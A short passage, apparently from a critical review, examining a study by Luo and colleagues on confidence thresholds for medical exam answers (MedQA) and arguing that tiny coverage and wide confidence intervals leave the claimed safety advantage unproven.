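If users will see only answers above a confidence threshold, the developer should choose the threshold on one audited sample, test it on another, and report how many answers passed. Luo and colleagues tried this on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target of 75 per cent accuracy. The model trained with the RLCR reward reached 81.0 per cent on the questions used to choose the threshold but only 72.2 per cent on 1,273 new ones. The model trained with their own reward reached 78.9 per cent on both.

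They conclude that only their method meets the target with reasonable coverage. But the thresholds let through only 1.4 per cent of the new questions for one model and 3.0 per cent for the other. The first model answered 13 of its 18 questions correctly, and the second answered 30 of its 38. The 95 per cent intervals for accuracy run from 49 to 88 per cent and from 64 to 89 per cent, so the test can't show which model is safer.
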